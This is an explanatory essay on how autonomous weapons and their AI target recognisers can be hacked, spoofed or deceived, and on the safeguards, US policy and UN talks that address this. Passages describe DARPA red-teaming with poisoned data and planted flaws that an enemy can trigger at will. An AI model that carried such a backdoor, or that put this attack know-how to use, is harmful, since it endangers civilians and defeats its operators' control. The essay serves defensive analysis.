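Some safeguards apply to the whole weapon, whichever input an enemy attacks. They matter because a defense for one input may not protect another. A better antenna, for example, won't protect a drone from a forged database entry or a plywood decoy. Armies can try to break into their own weapons, limit what a corrupted weapon can reach, have a person approve each strike, and agree on rules with other countries.

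### What happened when testers attacked American weapons

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the Senate, reviewed tests in which the military's own specialists tried to break into weapons. From 2012 to 2017, they routinely found that nearly all weapon systems under development had flaws serious enough to make a mission fail. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018).

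Many of the methods were simple. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could see what they saw and manipulate the system. In one test the intrusion alarm worked, but it showed red so often that the operators had stopped paying attention.

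GAO named none of the weapons, and the military had not tested all of them. Some did better than others, and Lygaas, a reporter who covered the audit, mentions one that kept out remote users but not insiders. Makers can fix flaws before delivery, but one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier assessment. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because testers usually had days or weeks while a hostile state can spend years. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), GAO concluded that the Pentagon likely had "an entire generation" of systems designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity.

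In a follow-up audit in 2021, GAO found that the military was testing more and had better access to specialists. But some of the contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when officials signed them, so the government had no clear standard for rejecting insecure work. In a 2025 memo, the US Army said its new command network lacked access limits and logs, which suggests basic weaknesses were still reaching prototypes.

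### What a mathematical proof can protect

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. In 2012 DARPA began applying such proofs to vehicles in a project called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

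When the project started, a team of hackers working for DARPA could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Engineers then moved important parts of its software to seL4, a very small kernel (the core program that controls which other programs can use the memory and devices). seL4 keeps each program in its own compartment and lets it communicate only over connections the designers have allowed. Its developers had proved that its roughly 9,000 lines of code always behave as specified, which took them about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

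In 2015 DARPA gave the hackers six weeks and let them start inside one compartment, which ran non-essential software, but they never reached the flight controls. This is good evidence for the method, since a real enemy would rarely start with so much access.

The proof covers the separation between the compartments. It assumes that the processor works as its makers describe and that the designers allowed the right connections. An intruder in the camera's compartment could still send false pictures over the camera's normal connection. The Little Bird could fly safely without the camera's pictures, but a drone that attacks whatever its vision model recognises needs them to choose its target safely. Nobody can prove that a vision model always recognises a tank, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in every picture.

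In 2025 DARPA started the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to test AI of this kind. It is setting up teams to attack the AI in ground and air vehicles that the military expects to use within a few years. The teams' methods include poisoned data, deceptive patterns, model theft, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. Most published experiments try one method at a time, but an enemy might combine them, for example by jamming a drone's satellite receiver until it navigates by camera and then deceiving the camera.

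DARPA's public description of SABER covers methods but gives no failure rates. The military would probably keep any list of working attacks secret anyway, so outsiders may never learn much about how its weapons performed in testing.

If a target recogniser makes no serious mistake in 300 independent trials, its true error rate under those conditions is probably below 1 per cent (the usual rule, for 95 per cent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of trials). This estimate no longer applies once an enemy chooses the conditions.

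### Limits on place and time

Some attacks will get past any test, so armies also try to limit the damage a corrupted weapon can do. The simplest limit is a boundary that the crew loads before take-off. The drone won't attack anything outside it. This limit depends on an accurate position, so counterfeit satellite signals that shift the drone's reported position also shift the area in which it will attack.

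A time limit is harder to falsify. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day and needs no outside signal, so an enemy can't change it by radio if the software ignores satellite time. The timer also limits distance. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 30 minutes can reach any point within 36 kilometres, an area of about 4,100 square kilometres, even if its satellite receiver gives a false position. A ten-minute limit would cut the range to 12 kilometres and the area to about 450 square kilometres, although wind could carry it somewhat farther. The timer has to run on a circuit that an intruder in the main computer can't reset, and the drone has to become harmless when the time is up.

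Designers also need a rule for conflicting data. If satellite signals place a drone in one valley and terrain pictures place it in another, the cautious rule is to call off the attack. An enemy who knows the rule can create conflicting data on purpose to protect a launcher from attack. Losing a drone this way is usually better than bombing the wrong valley. The rule is a poor one for a missile interceptor, because a false conflict in the data would let the incoming missile through.

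An enemy can try to deliberately trigger whatever a drone is programmed to do when something goes wrong. Ukrainian soldiers already keep some Russian drones circling by exploiting their response to signal loss. If a drone is programmed to land, the enemy may capture it intact, along with its cryptographic keys. If it is programmed to blow itself up, the debris may hit someone. Designers should choose the response that does the least harm when an enemy triggers it repeatedly, which may not be the one that works best for occasional faults.

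### How an enemy could attack the abort command

An abort command lets a person stop an attack after launch. It also gives an enemy another message to block or forge. If the enemy blocks it, the result depends on what the drone does when it receives no message.

| Rule for the drone | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unless somebody orders a stop | The operator can't stop the attack | A false "stop" saves the target |
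| Stop unless permission keeps arriving | The attack fails | A false "continue" overrides the operator |

An army whose drones fly through constant jamming will be tempted by the first rule, but one that worries most about civilians should choose the second. Good authentication makes forgery very difficult under either rule, which leaves jamming as the main problem.

The second rule can also fail without enemy interference. Suppose a drone should receive permission every ten seconds during a five-minute attack, and each of the 30 messages has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting lost. If one missing message stops the attack, the attack will fail 96 per cent of the time. If the drone stops only after three missing messages in a row, lost messages will stop only about 2.5 per cent of attacks. But after the operator stops sending permission, the drone may fly on for up to 30 seconds,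 or 600 metres at 20 metres per second, and could hit something in that time.

A separate receiver that can only stop the weapon would reduce the danger from a stolen key. An intruder with that key could stop attacks but not choose new targets. The receiver adds cost and weight, and the enemy can still jam it.

### When a human reviewer can catch a falsehood

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Nobody had tampered with the system, but to catch tampering a reviewer needs what Petrov had, a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first.

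In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both airmen. The missile system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the electronic check that should have identified it as friendly did not work. The crew controlled the launch, but they had very little time and were relying on false information. People can also misread accurate information. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's own records showed it climbing.

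Human approval is therefore a useful defence only if the reviewer can look at something the enemy hasn't falsified.

| What the enemy falsified | What might reveal it | When the reviewer will probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A social media post | A recent satellite image | The screen shows only the post and a score |
| Who is carrying a phone | A voice or a face | Every source depends on that phone |
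| A target database | An old backup, or a public website | Lawyers and planners all read the same entry |
| A camera picture | The live video, if the object is large enough | The decoy also looks real to people |
| A drone's position | A landmark in the video | The drone is over fields, or has no video link |

Reviewers also need time. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions could not have consulted most of the sources in the middle column. The American officials who called off the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 had looked at the underlying intelligence and found that the report was wrong.

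An intruder who controls the approval screen, as GAO's testers did in one case, could show the officer a barracks and send the drone the coordinates of a clinic. One defence is a read-back, like the one air traffic controllers use with pilots. The drone sends the target it has received to a second, separate screen, and a second person compares it with the target on the officer's screen. This catches a difference between the target the officer approved and the one the drone received. It doesn't catch a clinic that was entered in the database as a barracks, because both screens will show the same false entry.

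### Whether autonomy makes weapons easier to hack

Some supporters of autonomy argue that it removes the link an enemy could jam or hijack. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have sent it false commands in flight.

An army that loses most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to let software finish the attack. Hijacking is a much weaker reason, because authentication already makes it very difficult. An army worried only about hijacking could switch on authentication and keep its human operators.

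Critics reply that software has to replace the operator's judgement with sensor data, stored maps and a trained model, all of which an enemy can corrupt. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a faulty autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type could fail in the same way.

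Suppose an army launches 200 drones, each with a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. On average, four will attack the wrong object. If their mistakes are independent, more than ten will do so in well under 1 per cent of such launches. If one shared flaw causes all the mistakes, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 200 drones will attack the wrong object and a 98 per cent chance that none will. An enemy who planted the flaw can also choose when to trigger it, so a long record of safe flights is weak evidence that the drones are safe.

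Two hundred human pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same minute, and the first few to see a school on camera can warn the rest. But they can all receive the same false target list, and more than 100,000 people now use Maven. Keeping a person in charge of each drone doesn't prevent repeated mistakes if they all depend on one database.

The critics have the better argument about deliberate corruption, at least for weapons that search for their own targets. Their argument is less convincing for a drone whose operator selects a vehicle and lets software steer the last kilometre. At 40 metres per second that takes 25 seconds, so an enemy has little time to interfere and few targets to substitute. Failure rates for piloted and autonomous drones facing the same attacks would be better evidence than any of these arguments, but armies rarely publish them.

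### The American directive

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions from the operator. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

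The directive lists cyberattacks among the possible causes of weapon failure, along with infiltration of suppliers, jamming, spoofing, decoys, human error and software bugs. The list doesn't name falsified target records, though it includes other enemy actions. A weapon that meets the directive should therefore be protected against most of the attacks in this field, but the public can't check how thorough the reviews are. The department can also change the directive, which doesn't bind any other country.

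### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider safeguards, such as cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. A state could consider authentication, reject it as too expensive and still follow the principle.

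The expert group that led the talks then spent three years on more detailed rules. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no clause on hacking or spoofing, but several of its measures would limit the damage from such attacks. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, test weapons in realistic conditions, and make sure somebody can deactivate the weapons in time or that they deactivate themselves.

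Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters "without human intervention". The drafters had machine learning in mind, and the clause does not account for hackers. A weapon that accepted new targets from a hacker would comply with the literal wording, because the hacker is human. Changing the phrase to "without authorised human intervention" would help.

The draft would also have restricted the weapons to military targets, but that restriction had been removed by August 2026, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted governments to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. By contrast, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon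 strikes.

This limit would also make false data less useful to an enemy. A warship is a military target wherever it is, but a sawmill becomes one only if soldiers use it, and an army learns about such use from online posts, phone records and registers that an enemy could have falsified. If a weapon could attack only tanks, a faked photograph of soldiers at a sawmill could not make it attack the sawmill, though it would still be vulnerable to spoofing, decoys and tampered software.

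The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon just because it can supply one with targets.

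Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of every new weapon. On Sari's broad reading, these reviews might also have to cover the weapon's data sources, and reviewers could then ask who can edit a database and whether anyone would notice a change. The group's chair insisted that the new wording meant the same as the old, so it isn't clear that governments intended the broad reading.

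At the treaty's review conference in November, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For now, states have only the existing law of war,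 their own policies and non-binding texts.

### Who is responsible for a hijacked weapon

If an enemy soldier hijacked a drone and sent it into a school, the soldier's state would be responsible for the attack, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The soldier could also be tried for a war crime. The drone's owner might share the blame, because the law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a court could ask why an army launched an armed drone that accepted unauthenticated commands. The owner's liability might depend on whether its commanders knew of the flaw and had a safer drone available.

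If the enemy only falsified the data, the owner's forces still decided to attack. Lawyers usually judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer deceived by a good forgery may therefore have broken no law, while one who ignored a recent satellite image may have broken it. The enemy may lawfully use decoys and false information to mislead an army, but planting data to get a school bombed would be very hard to defend as lawful.

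Under the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), people and states, not machines, remain responsible, and states must be able to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Investigators would first have to find out whether somebody hijacked the weapon, deceived it or did neither, and an explosion may destroy most of the evidence. An army could also blame hackers for its own mistake, which would be harder if a record of every command were stored away from the drone.
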